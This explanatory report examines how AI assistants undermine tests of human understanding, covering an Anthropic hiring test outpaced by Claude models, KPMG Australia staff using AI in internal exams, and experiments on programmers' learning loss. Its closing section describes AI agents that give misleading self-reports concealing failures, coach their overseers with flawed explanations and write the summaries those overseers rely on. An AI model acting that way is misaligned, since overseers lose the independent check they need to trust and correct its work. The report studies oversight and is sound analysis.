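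Cosmetic changes to interview questions fail quickly. In Mroczka's example, a girl called Mia must find two numbered cards that add up to 18 to unlock a birthday present. Without the story, this is Two Sum, one of the most popular puzzles on LeetCode, and ChatGPT solves it easily. Deeper changes also depend on a weakness in current models, which is what Ansari meant by friction in university assessment.

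The follow-up questions look more durable. About a third of the interviewers had changed how they ask. Some test whether candidates can explain and predict what the program does by asking what a particular line does, or what would happen if they deleted it. A Netflix interviewer repeats an earlier question in different words five minutes later to check whether the answers are consistent. One at DoorDash asks questions in rapid succession, which hinders candidates who have to type each question into an assistant, but is much less effective against those whose phones are listening.

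### Anthropic's take-home test

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how a hiring test at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, failed as models improved. Its author, Hume, designed the test for performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on specialised chips. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 candidates have taken the test and Anthropic has hired dozens of them. Unlike most of Anthropic's take-home tests, this one always allowed AI help, because the engineers would have it on the job. Hume expected a long problem to leave room for human skill, since such problems were harder for AI to solve completely.

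He wrote a simulator of an imaginary chip and gave candidates a slow program to speed up on it. They could split the work across several processor cores, make one instruction handle many numbers at once, or pack several instructions into each clock cycle. The first version of the test also contained a bug for them to find, which rewarded those who built their own debugging tools. Candidates had four hours, and the problem was deep enough that even the strongest didn't finish.

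| Version | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fix a bug, then speed up a program on the imaginary chip | Claude Opus 4 beat almost all applicants |
| Second | The same problem, starting where Opus 4 struggled | Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicant |
| Replacement that Hume abandoned | Rearrange data on a chip without memory conflicts | Opus 4.5 solved it when it had longer to think |
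| Third | Short puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of instructions | Opus 4.5 failed in Hume's tests |

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the second version of the test there. He also dropped the multicore part, which Claude had solved, and added new features to the chip. He cut the time limit to two hours because the longer test was delaying hiring by weeks.

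The second version lasted several months. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. It then stopped because it concluded, as most people do, that the speed of the chip's memory made further progress impossible. When Hume told it how fast a solution could be, it found the trick that gets around the limit. After two hours, it had matched the best human score, which a candidate had achieved with heavy help from Claude 4.

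Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted candidates to be able to stand out while using AI, as they must at work. Others suggested passing only candidates who substantially outperformed Claude working alone. But people typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Claude would be far ahead by then, so their best strategy might have been to let it work and watch.

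Hume next tried a problem from his own work, rearranging data on a chip so that no two operations needed the same part of memory at once. Opus 4.5 found an approach he hadn't thought of, so he changed the problem to block it. The model solved the new version when he gave it longer to think. He concluded that the problem was too common, because engineers on many platforms had struggled with it and the model's training data included plenty of their experience.

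His third version borrows from Zachtronics games, a series of programming puzzles with very restricted instructions. Candidates solve several small puzzles in as few instructions as possible. They get no debugging tools, but can build their own or have an AI model build them. Opus 4.5 failed, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still beat it. Hume says he regrets that the new test no longer resembles the job.

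Anthropic's test first stopped screening out weaker candidates, who could pass with Claude's work. Hume could still identify the strongest candidates by how far they outperformed the model, until Opus 4.5 made that impossible. The test would therefore have stopped being useful earlier for an employer that needs only to exclude weak candidates.

The first version lasted about 15 months and the second only several months. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a test can become obsolete even if nobody leaks it or breaks the rules. Claude models also solved a live interview question that Hume wrote in 2023. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second, but Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions are no more resistant. Hume's account stops at Opus 4.5, which newer Claude models have since surpassed, so his results don't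 show how long the third version will last.

People do better with more time. When Hume wrote, the fastest human solution to the original problem still beat Claude's best, even when Claude had many hours of computing. Opus 4.5 scored about 1,790 clock cycles in a casual session and 1,487 after eleven and a half hours (lower is better). But few candidates will spend a week on an application, so employers can't extend a test very far to keep ahead of the models. Most employers also have less warning than Anthropic, which could try its test on Claude models before releasing them. Other companies should rerun their tests on the best available models whenever a new one comes out, and expect to replace the tests.

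### Interviews that allow AI

Half of the 24 hiring professionals in Mahmoud and colleagues' survey let candidates use AI in technical interviews, most commonly because candidates will be expected to use it at work. Some of those who don't allow it want to see basic skills first, saying that people without those skills can't build good software with AI.

Google is trying a "code comprehension" round in which candidates use an AI assistant to find bugs in existing code and make it run faster. Interviewers will judge how well candidates write prompts, check the AI's output and debug, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*, which cites an internal document seen by Business Insider. The pilot, which Google planned for the second half of 2026, covers junior and mid-level jobs on some American teams, and candidates use Google's Gemini model,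 according to Northeastern University's *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026).

Meta has also added an AI-assisted coding round. Danit Nativ Navon, an engineering manager there, was surprised that the criteria hardly changed. Interviewers still judge how candidates explore a problem, write code, check it and communicate, according to LeadDev's *Think the technical interview is dead?* (2026), but the problems are larger and candidates work in a full code base. At the software company GitLab, the existing interview asked candidates to review code. GitLab's *AI-Native Hiring Working Group* concludes that this mainly measures skills that AI has made common. The company wants to judge design decisions, code comprehension and awareness of AI's limits instead.

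A remote coding interview measures different things depending on how much the interviewer watches. Hume found that if an assistant could complete the task alone, the finished code is weak evidence about the candidate. At Shopify, an online shopping company that lets candidates use any AI tool, head of engineering Farhan Thawar watches what they do when the tool produces bad code. He has seen candidates prompt the assistant again and again to fix a mistake they could have corrected by changing one character. Their finished programs might be good, but their behaviour suggests that they either can't find the error or have stopped looking for errors themselves.

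Watching candidates use an AI assistant helps only if the interviewer and candidate agree on what good use looks like. LeadDev reports that researchers at Cornell University and Fujitsu paired 16 software engineers in 12 simulated interviews that allowed AI assistants. Some candidates used the assistant quickly because they thought speed counted, while their interviewers wanted to see whether they understood the task and could explain the code. A capable engineer might have failed for following the wrong advice. Interviews with open-ended tasks are also harder to compare, because two candidates may take completely different approaches.

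### Does any of this predict job performance?

No published study appears to have linked results in AI-permitted interviews to later performance at work. Even before candidates used AI in interviews, Brown and Vaishampayan found little empirical research on how well alternative hiring methods work in software. In Lerner's survey, 75% of respondents thought that AI helps weaker candidates pass interviews they would otherwise fail. Lerner disagrees and compares AI-permitted interviews to open-book exams, which are often harder than students expect, but neither side has tracked the people who were hired.

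Hume offers some informal evidence that Anthropic's test identifies good engineers. An early candidate who far outscored the rest soon found a way around a software bug that was holding up a model launch, and several of the company's best engineers came straight from university with strong scores but little else on their CVs. He says scores on the third version match the quality of candidates' past work, but he gives no figures. Anthropic can't see how rejected candidates would have done in the job, so its evidence has the same range restriction problem as the older research.

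A study of whether interview scores predict job performance would be slow. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance a year later, which would be respectable for a hiring test. A company would need about 85 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if it hired only high scorers. A company that recruits 40 engineers a year would need about two years to hire them and another year to see how the last ones performed. The second version of Anthropic's test lasted several months, so a company studying a similar test would probably stop using it long before the results came in.

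## Staff exams at KPMG Australia

Employers test their staff, often with a short online quiz at the end of a compulsory course. KPMG Australia belongs to one of the Big Four, the accounting networks that audit most large companies. In 2025 it found that one of its partners had used an AI tool to answer a quiz for a course about AI.

### The partner and the manual

The partner took the course, which HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* describes as mandatory, in July 2025. The course material recommended downloading a reference manual. Staff could consult the manual during the open-book test, but the firm prohibited them from uploading it to an AI tool. The partner uploaded it anyway to answer a question, and KPMG's monitoring detected this in August. After an investigation, the firm decided to deduct more than A$10,000 from the partner's future income. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner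 in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026), which carried the Financial Times' account, reports that the firm also made the partner redo the test.

The Australian Financial Review broke the story in February 2026, and AI Incident Database's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat* (2026) reproduces its article. Other accounts differ in details. Goreja's *KPMG partner fined A$10,000 for using AI tools to cheat* (2026) says that the course required participants to download the manual. The Financial Times reports that the partner used AI to help with "questions", while the Review mentions a single question.

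The number of answers the partner looked up affects what the pass meant. A partner who looked up one answer out of twenty would probably have passed anyway, but one who looked up all twenty would have shown nothing about their own understanding. The case therefore proves that the partner broke a rule, but not that they didn't understand the course.

The partner was also a registered company auditor. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, grants that status after assessing a person's qualifications and competence, and every KPMG partner who signs a statutory audit report holds it. Auditors at the firm increasingly work with AI. KPMG Australia's *Transparency Report 2025* (2025) describes software that scores a client's transactions to find the riskier ones, and says the firm's auditors can explain why some transactions get further testing. An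 auditor who can't explain this is in the same position as the claims manager who signs off fraud scores without understanding them.

### Twenty-eight cases

KPMG said it had found 28 cases of staff using AI in internal exams since July 2025, including the partner's. The other 27 people were managers or more junior staff. The firm has around 10,000 people and monitors over 20,000 internal tests a year.

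If staff take those tests evenly through the year, they took about 12,500 between July and mid-February. Twenty-eight cases would then be 0.22% of the tests, or about one in 450.

That rate is a minimum because it counts only what the firm's tools detected. Uploading a manual is relatively easy to detect on a work computer, but someone who uses their own phone or a home laptop leaves much less for the firm to find. Andrew Yates, then the chief executive, said KPMG had kept adding technology to block access to AI during tests. Those blocks may only move some of the cheating to phones.

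The true rate behind the count of 28 depends on what share of cases the monitoring caught. It would be about 0.4% if the monitoring caught half of all cases, 4.5% if it caught one in 20, and 22% if it caught one in 100.

The firm may not monitor every test. KPMG Australia's *Impact Plan 2025 Databook* (2025) reports 9,637 people and 100% completion of courses on integrity and on privacy and security, and the transparency report also gives 100% for yearly independence training. If everyone took all three courses and each ended in a test, that alone would be nearly 29,000 tests a year. Either some courses end without a test or "over 20,000" leaves out many tests.

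Yates also said that the firm found people using AI against its policy as soon as it began monitoring in 2024, so staff may have been doing this for some time before then.

### Sharing answers before AI

Staff at audit firms cheated on internal tests long before they had AI assistants. Cheating was widespread at KPMG Australia between 2016 and 2020. *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* (Ho, 2021) reports that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, censured the firm and fined it US$450,000 in September 2021.

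Accounts differ on who took part. Hindustan Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined $7,000 for using AI to cheat* refers to more than 1,100 partners, but the firm had about 690 partners in 2024. Scottish Financial News' *KPMG Australia penalises partner for using AI to cheat* gives the figure as 1,100 staff, which is much more plausible.

Regulators have also fined other firms in the Big Four networks:

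| Firm | Year | Penalty | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, United States | 2019 | US$50 million | Sharing exam answers, and altering past audit work |
| KPMG, United Kingdom | 2022 | US$7.7 million | Several offences, including failing to deal with exam cheating |
| Ernst & Young, United States | 2022 | US$100 million | Cheating on ethics exams for accountants |
| Deloitte, PwC and EY, Netherlands | 2025 | US$8.5 million in total | Widespread exam misconduct |

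The American cases come from Thomson Reuters' *US audit regulator imposes record penalty on KPMG Netherlands for exam cheating*, which is mainly about cheating by hundreds of professionals at KPMG's Dutch firm. The other two come from City AM's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat on internal training*.

To share answers, someone has to sit the test first and pass them on, which leaves messages for an investigator to find and colleagues who might report it. Shared answers also go out of date, so a firm can defend itself by rewriting the questions or drawing them at random from a large bank. Someone with an AI tool can cheat alone and get a new answer to whatever question comes up, in wording that needn't match anyone else's, so rewriting the quiz every month wouldn't help. A supervised room would stop both kinds of cheating, and the accountancy body ACCA has moved most of its exams back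 into centres.

At the present pace, KPMG would find about 180 people using AI over four years, against more than 1,100 who shared answers between 2016 and 2020. Staff may have become much more honest after the fine, or the monitoring tools may be missing most of the cheating. The comparison can't show which, because the two figures come from different kinds of search.

### What the open book still tested

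Yates called the tests "open-book knowledge checks following internal training courses". Staff may consult the manual during such a test, so it doesn't measure memory, whether or not they use an AI tool. The tool replaces the work staff would otherwise do to find the answer.

A course about AI might ask who must approve a new AI tool before a team may use it. A staff member can answer by searching the manual for "approve" and copying out the job title. This requires almost no understanding, so the question is little worse as a test of understanding if she uses an AI tool instead.

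In the second question, an assistant has summarised 40 property leases for an audit, and one is listed with a 99-year term that nobody on the team remembers seeing. The staff member has to choose what the auditor should do first. The manual doesn't cover leases, so she has to recognise that the question is about checking an assistant's output against the source rather than, for example, confidentiality. Then she has to find the relevant passage, notice any exceptions and decide how it applies to a lease. If she uploads the manual, the tool can do all of this, and she can choose the right answer without working out what kind of problem it was.

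AI assistants therefore weaken good questions more than poor ones. Suppose a quiz has 20 questions with four options each and a pass mark of 16. If 14 questions are simple look-ups, someone who understands nothing can find those answers with a word search and guess the other six. She needs two correct guesses to pass, which she will get 47% of the time, so that quiz was already a poor test before AI assistants. If only six questions are look-ups and 14 need judgement, she will pass less than once in a thousand attempts. An assistant that gets 95% of questions right would pass either version more than 99% of the time.

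The quiz is also meant to make people open the manual. Even a dull look-up question sends a reader to the right page, where she may notice the paragraph above the answer. Uploading the manual to an AI assistant removes that chance too, and an AI agent could also play the training videos for her.

A retake has the same weaknesses as the original unless the conditions change. If the partner retook the open-book quiz alone at a desk without using a phone, passing would show that the partner could find answers in a manual.

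KPMG could have tested a task closer to its staff's work. In 2025 Deloitte Australia, a rival firm, agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 government report after errors linked to AI came to light, including a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist. A course on using AI at work should prepare staff to catch such errors, so the test could give them a two-page draft with its sources and ask which claims the sources support. If staff take the test at home, though, a good assistant may find the bad reference for them.

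Live questions are harder to pass on to an AI assistant, and the firm could put them to a sample of staff. It could pick 400 people at random from those who passed the AI course, ring each of them the same day for ten minutes, and ask them to explain two of their answers and work through one new case. The calls would take examiners about 67 hours. If 40 of the 400 couldn't explain their own answers, the firm would know that roughly 7% to 13% of its passes were unsound. Some of those 40 would have made lucky guesses rather than cheated, and a few might freeze on the phone, but the result would still be a better estimate of what staff understood than a count of uploads.

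### Rewards for finishing

According to the transparency report, partners and staff in the audit practice averaged 44 hours of mandatory learning in the year to June 2025 and completed all of it.

When KPMG decides on the promotion and pay of partners, directors and managers, it considers quality measures that include whether they have completed their mandatory training. The other measures include the results of internal and ASIC inspections of their audits, which are much closer to a test of competence. Someone who clicks through the training counts as having completed it, just like someone who learns the material thoroughly. A busy partner therefore has a reason to finish quickly and, apart from conscience or interest in the subject, little reason to learn more than the quiz requires.

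The firm also wants people to use AI. It awarded its people 7,300 badges for AI training in the year to June 2025, and 5,000 of them used its in-house assistant, KymChat, each month, against a target of 3,000. Hindustan Times, citing The Guardian, reported that KPMG partners were also due to be assessed on their use of AI tools in their 2026 performance reviews. Uploading a long document to an assistant and asking it a question is one of the most common uses of these tools at work. KPMG asked staff not to do this during a half-hour exam that they took alone, with the manual already saved on the computer.

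A firm isn't hypocritical if it wants its auditors to use AI at work and also wants to know what they understand without it. But a ban can't reliably prevent people from using AI on a quiz they take alone, just as it can't on a take-home essay. For a course about using AI, KPMG could also have allowed it and marked staff on how well they checked its answers.

The firm's fine may deter some staff, because A$10,000 is a lot to pay for saving a few minutes. It will deter them less if they believe the firm catches only uploads from work computers.

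In December 2025, the Australian Financial Review's Rear Window column reported that a handful of first-year staff had also used AI, in their case to collude on internal training. This combined the old method, collusion, with the new one, though the February article gives no details of how they did it. New staff have the most to lose from skipping the learning, since they have little experience to fall back on.

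### Who has to report it

Australian audit firms don't have to tell ASIC about misconduct such as exam cheating unless the relevant professional body makes a disciplinary finding. Instead, individuals are expected to report themselves to that body, which is a weak arrangement because it relies first on the person with the most to lose. This partner self-reported to Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand (CA ANZ), which opened an investigation.

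KPMG maintains that it told ASIC about the cheating voluntarily, during their regular discussions. ASIC told Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, that before the December column appeared the firm had filed no report about auditors cheating with AI. Both statements could be true if the firm raised the matter informally. After the column, ASIC contacted KPMG, which then disclosed that a partner was involved.

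At a Senate hearing in February, ASIC commissioner Kate O'Rourke said the matter showed the limits of the regulator's powers over the Big Four. Pocock, who wants stronger reporting rules, said, "Self-reporting unethical behaviour -- what a joke." Yates said KPMG already reminded people who broke the rules to notify the relevant bodies, and would now check that they had. This is an improvement, but the firm must still discover the cheating first.

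CA ANZ was still examining the auditor in June 2026, according to CAalley's *Chartered Accountants [CA ANZ] to probe big four over data leaks* (2026). By then the firm faced a larger scandal over the misuse of confidential client information. Yates left in May over the firm's handling of the whistleblower, Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Australia CEO Departs Over Whistleblower Case Handling* (2026) reported. The client-information scandal, rather than the AI quiz, also led CA ANZ to carry out a wider review of how KPMG handles confidential information and promotes ethical conduct. That review is now complete, and the firm says in its *KPMG Action Plan* (2026) that it accepted all the suggestions.

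The same scandal may do more to change the rules than the quiz did. The Big Four are largely outside ASIC's supervision because they operate as partnerships, but the Australian government has flagged reforms that could change this, according to The Business Times' *‘Our own failings’: Scandal-hit KPMG Australia to cut nearly 400 jobs* (2026).

In February, KPMG promised to give a separate count of AI cheating when it reported its annual results. KPMG Australia's (2026) results announcement of 24 August contains no such figure, although the firm normally puts its conduct statistics in a separate databook. A count would be welcome but hard to interpret on its own, because a rise could mean that staff were cheating with AI more often or that the firm had become better at catching them.

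## Programmers tested without their AI assistant

KPMG could count the staff it caught using AI but could not measure how much less they had learned. Experimenters can measure this by having some people work with an assistant and others without one, then giving everyone the same test without an assistant. Several recent experiments have done this with programmers.

### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

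Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio with or without an AI assistant. Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python, lets a program do several things at once, such as fetching records while a timer runs. Shen did the work on a fellowship at Anthropic, where Tamkin works, but the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

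The 52 participants came from a crowd-work platform and got $150 each. They all wrote Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants, but none had used the Trio library. Twenty-nine had at least seven years' coding experience.

After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that prints every second while other functions run, then code to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Both groups had instructions and could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to both tasks. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could.

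Then everyone took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. It tested debugging (diagnosing errors in code), code reading (working out what code does) and conceptual understanding (the principles behind the library). Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because small syntax mistakes, which a web search can fix, would have affected the scores.

The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also reports the gap as 17%, but the difference it gives, 4.15 points out of 27, is 15%. The estimate is imprecise, since the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points on the 27-point scale. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the AI group would outscore a random member of the other group about 30% of the time.

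The assistant saved little time. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned from their mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median AI user. For example, if a programmer forgets to put "await" before certain functions, the functions never run, and Python prints a warning. Someone who has to work out what that warning means learns one of the ideas the quiz tested. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't control who ran into which errors, and the comparison of question types wasn't part of the study's original plan.

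### Why the finished code hid the gap

All 26 AI users finished the second task, but four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time. A manager who saw only the finished code would have concluded that the AI group knew Trio better. Programmers without an assistant have to understand something about Trio to finish, so their working code is reasonable evidence of understanding. A programmer whose assistant can write the whole solution can finish without that understanding. The quiz revealed the difference in understanding because it tested the same ideas without the assistant.

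Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
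| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check the code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. The four who delegated everything were the fastest, so a manager who judged by speed would have ranked them first. People who copied the assistant's code out by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

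Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table doesn't show that asking conceptual questions causes better scores. Those who asked conceptual questions may already have been better programmers. The groups are also small, and the 86% comes from two people.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble securing their test. In their first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it. In the second, with stricter warnings, about 25% still did, although they had no job or degree at stake. The researchers then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording, and found no further AI use in the no-AI group or in the quiz. The recordings also showed people scrolling between questions to find answers in code printed elsewhere in the quiz, so the researchers split it into separate pages.

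In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a newer kind of tool, a coding agent that edits the user's files directly. They had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent. The rest wrote most of the code themselves, with help from a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code.

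The agent users built better websites than the chatbot users but understood them less. When asked which of two equivalent pieces of code was in their own program, they were right 59% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the chatbot users were right 96% of the time. They scored 63% on questions about what a piece of code was for, and the chatbot users scored 86%. The two groups did about equally well at predicting what would happen if the code changed, with 74% for agent users and 75% for chatbot users. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions were too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without knowing the code.

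The study also shows that finished work can hide differences in skill. Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming beforehand built better websites. Among those who used the agent, prior knowledge made no clear difference to website quality, but it still predicted how well they answered the questions.

### Reading code with an assistant

In these two experiments, people used AI to write code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, 20 students used it to read code that somebody else had written. This was the experiment in which participants reacted more slowly with AI but didn't report significantly more effort. Each student studied six pieces of Java code, about 30 to 70 lines long, three with Google's Gemini and three without, and took a quiz without Gemini after each one.

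The code stayed on the screen during the quiz, so a student could have skimmed Gemini's summary and put off reading the code until the questions appeared. The quiz would then have measured how well students read without AI in both conditions. To discourage this, the researchers allowed only 2 to 3 minutes for the four questions, depending on the length of the code. They also made students spend at least 2.5 to 3.5 minutes on the code before starting the quiz. These limits can't rule out some late reading, since a quick student can reread 30 lines in two minutes.

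The average scores were almost identical, 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, but the quiz was probably too easy to reveal a difference.

To measure mental effort, the researchers attached a small motor to each student's shoulder or arm. It buzzed every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. A slower response suggests the main task is taking more attention. In the AI condition, students responded 12.7% more slowly while reading and 6.9% more slowly during the quiz, when they could no longer use Gemini.

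The researchers think that AI users understood the code less well when they began the quiz and had to work harder to answer. They accept that extra effort can also be a sign of closer engagement, and scores were too high for the experiment to show which explanation is right. About a quarter of the students said they had relied on the AI's explanations instead of reading the code.

### Practice and exams in Türkiye

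The largest of these trials took place in Türkiye, where secondary-school students who practised mathematics with unguided GPT-4 scored about 17% lower on an unaided exam. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) say in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that these students used the assistant as a "crutch". According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms at one large school, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

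The 17% is relative to the score of the students who practised with only textbooks and notes. Calculated the same way, Shen and Tamkin's AI group scored about 25% lower.

The guarded tutor drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who used this tutor solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI, while the unguided group solved 48% more. On the exam, students who had used the guarded tutor did no better or worse than those without AI.

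### Judging one's own understanding

Asking staff whether they understand their work may give an employer only a rough idea of whether they do. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who said they understood their code tended to score higher on questions about it, but their ratings accounted for only about a third of the variation in scores. Knowing a student's rating would reduce the typical error in guessing their score by only about 18%.

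In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. On average, participants underestimated their scores, by 0.93 of a question among those who had worked without AI and 0.53 among those who had used an ordinary AI assistant. The difference could be due to chance. Individual predictions varied widely, though. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one in ten of those who had used the ordinary assistant overestimated their score by two questions or more.

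*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues that points the other way. People scored about 3 points higher with AI but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. They were judging work done with the assistant, and people may be more realistic when predicting their results on a separate test. So an employer might get a more accurate answer by asking "could you explain this tomorrow without the assistant?" than by asking "did you do this well?"

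Self-certification can also penalize people for admitting that they are confused, which these experiments did not. A claims manager who refuses to sign a required statement that she understands the fraud software may lose the right to approve claims. The company therefore learns very little if she signs, though it should believe her if she admits that she doesn't understand the software, since the admission is against her interest.

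### Four ways to test whether someone understands code

Researchers tested how well programmers understand code long before AI assistants existed. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) describes several methods. Researchers ask programmers to describe code, edit it or rate their own confidence, and some ask for opinions, such as a better name for a function. Qiao and colleagues treat finding a defect as a kind of editing, but the table lists it separately because a programmer can spot a fault without being able to fix it.

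| Test | Example | Can an assistant do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the code | Say what a function does | Yes, usually well |
| Rate your confidence | Score "I understand how my code works" from 1 to 5 | It doesn't need to, since anybody can choose 5 |
| Edit the code | Add a reset button to a game | Yes, and an agent can do it directly |
| Find the defect | Work out why a timer never prints | Often, depending on the fault |

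A person could use an assistant on any of the three tests that can produce a wrong answer, so none of them is secure by design. The tests differ in what they show when a person takes them alone.

A programmer can prepare a description by reading the assistant's explanation the night before, then pass the test without being able to reconstruct the reasoning. Qiao and colleagues also note that these explanations sometimes contain mistakes, which she would repeat.

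An editing test is harder to rehearse, but the result depends partly on the code the programmer starts with. Balepur and colleagues asked students to add features to their websites, this time with only the limited chatbot. Students who had used the agent did about as well as the others, even though they understood their code less, because the agent had given them better code to build on. A fair editing test should therefore give everyone the same program.

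Finding a defect is the kind of question closest to what a reviewer of AI-written code does. Shen and Tamkin found their largest gap on these questions, which is a reason to include them in any check of people who approve such code. But the tester has to plant a fault or know of one, and telling candidates that a fault exists gives them a clue they wouldn't have at work.

### How far the results reach

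All these experiments were short. Shen and Tamkin's participants spent about an hour on the study, whereas people normally learn a library over weeks or months. An AI user who scored 50% might have caught up after a week of real use, or fallen further behind by relying on the assistant every day.

The participants also had little reason to study. Shen and Tamkin told their participants to hurry, and only 16% of the students in Balepur and colleagues' study had expected to extend their code later. Staff who know a comprehension check is coming would probably read the assistant's code more carefully.

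The assistants were older models too. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be larger with agents, which write code with less input from the user.

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey about ordinary programming work, developers said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and less often stepped through it with a debugger. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before, but this was their own impression, and nobody counted the bugs they missed.

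None of these studies tested whether people with high quiz scores catch more real faults. Balepur and colleagues found that students who scored higher on the questions were better at extending their websites, but extending code is a different skill from noticing faults in it. A programmer answering a quiz question can give a few lines her full attention, while a reviewer at work may read thousands of lines that usually contain no faults.

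A company could check whether quiz scores predict how well programmers catch faults by giving them a quiz and then, starting a few weeks later, planting known faults in code they review in the normal way. It would need at least 85 programmers to have a good chance of detecting a modest link, as with hiring tests. Luck would largely decide who caught a single fault, so the company would have to plant several per person over some months and remove each one before the code went live.

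## AI systems that help their own overseers pass

An overseer is a person whose job is to check the work of an AI system, called the overseen system. The most convenient assistant for that job is often the overseen system itself. In the programming experiments, by contrast, the assistant was separate from what people had to understand. An OpenAI model helped programmers learn Trio, and its mistakes about Trio were unrelated to faults in Trio itself.

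Suppose an engineer at an AI company approves changes that an AI agent makes to the software that runs the company's experiments. Before each approval, she answers questions about the change so that the company knows a person understood it. The quickest way to prepare is to ask the agent, which wrote the change and is already open on her screen. She might instead ask a closely related model, such as a second copy of the same model, an earlier version, or another model that the same company trained on much of the same data.

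This differs from the claims manager's quiz in two ways. First, her assistant could be wrong about the fraud software, but not for the same reason the software was wrong about a claim. If the engineer's agent misread an instruction when it wrote the change, it will probably repeat the misreading when it describes the change, so its help tends to fail where the check should find a fault. Second, the company treats a pass as a reason to trust the agent's work. If the agent supplied the answers, the company is counting the agent's own account as independent confirmation.

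### Five channels

If the engineer pastes in the questions, the agent can answer the check itself. Some questions are about what the agent did, such as whether it ran all the tests, and its answers to those are self-reports. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures.

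An AI agent can also coach an engineer before the test. Supervision stops the agent from typing her answers, but the agent may already have taught her something false. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI system's help. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task when they later worked alone. According to *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when an AI system's decision is right but its explanation is flawed, most people try to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubt the decision. An engineer who can see that the code works may therefore accept a wrong explanation of why it works.

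An AI agent often writes the summary or documentation that its overseer studies, and some staff at AI companies say they now read little else. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models even to perceive the world. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of Astra, the company's leading model, read the output of another. The checker is then about as closely related as it could be to the system it checks. He thought that people were still reading the code one or one and a half generations of models ago. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". These remarks come from three people and don't show how common the practice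 is.

Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work. By its definition, Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task end to end from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Every such task therefore has a human approver, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't require the approver to understand the work. The figure measures how the work is divided, so it can't show whether the approvers are well informed.

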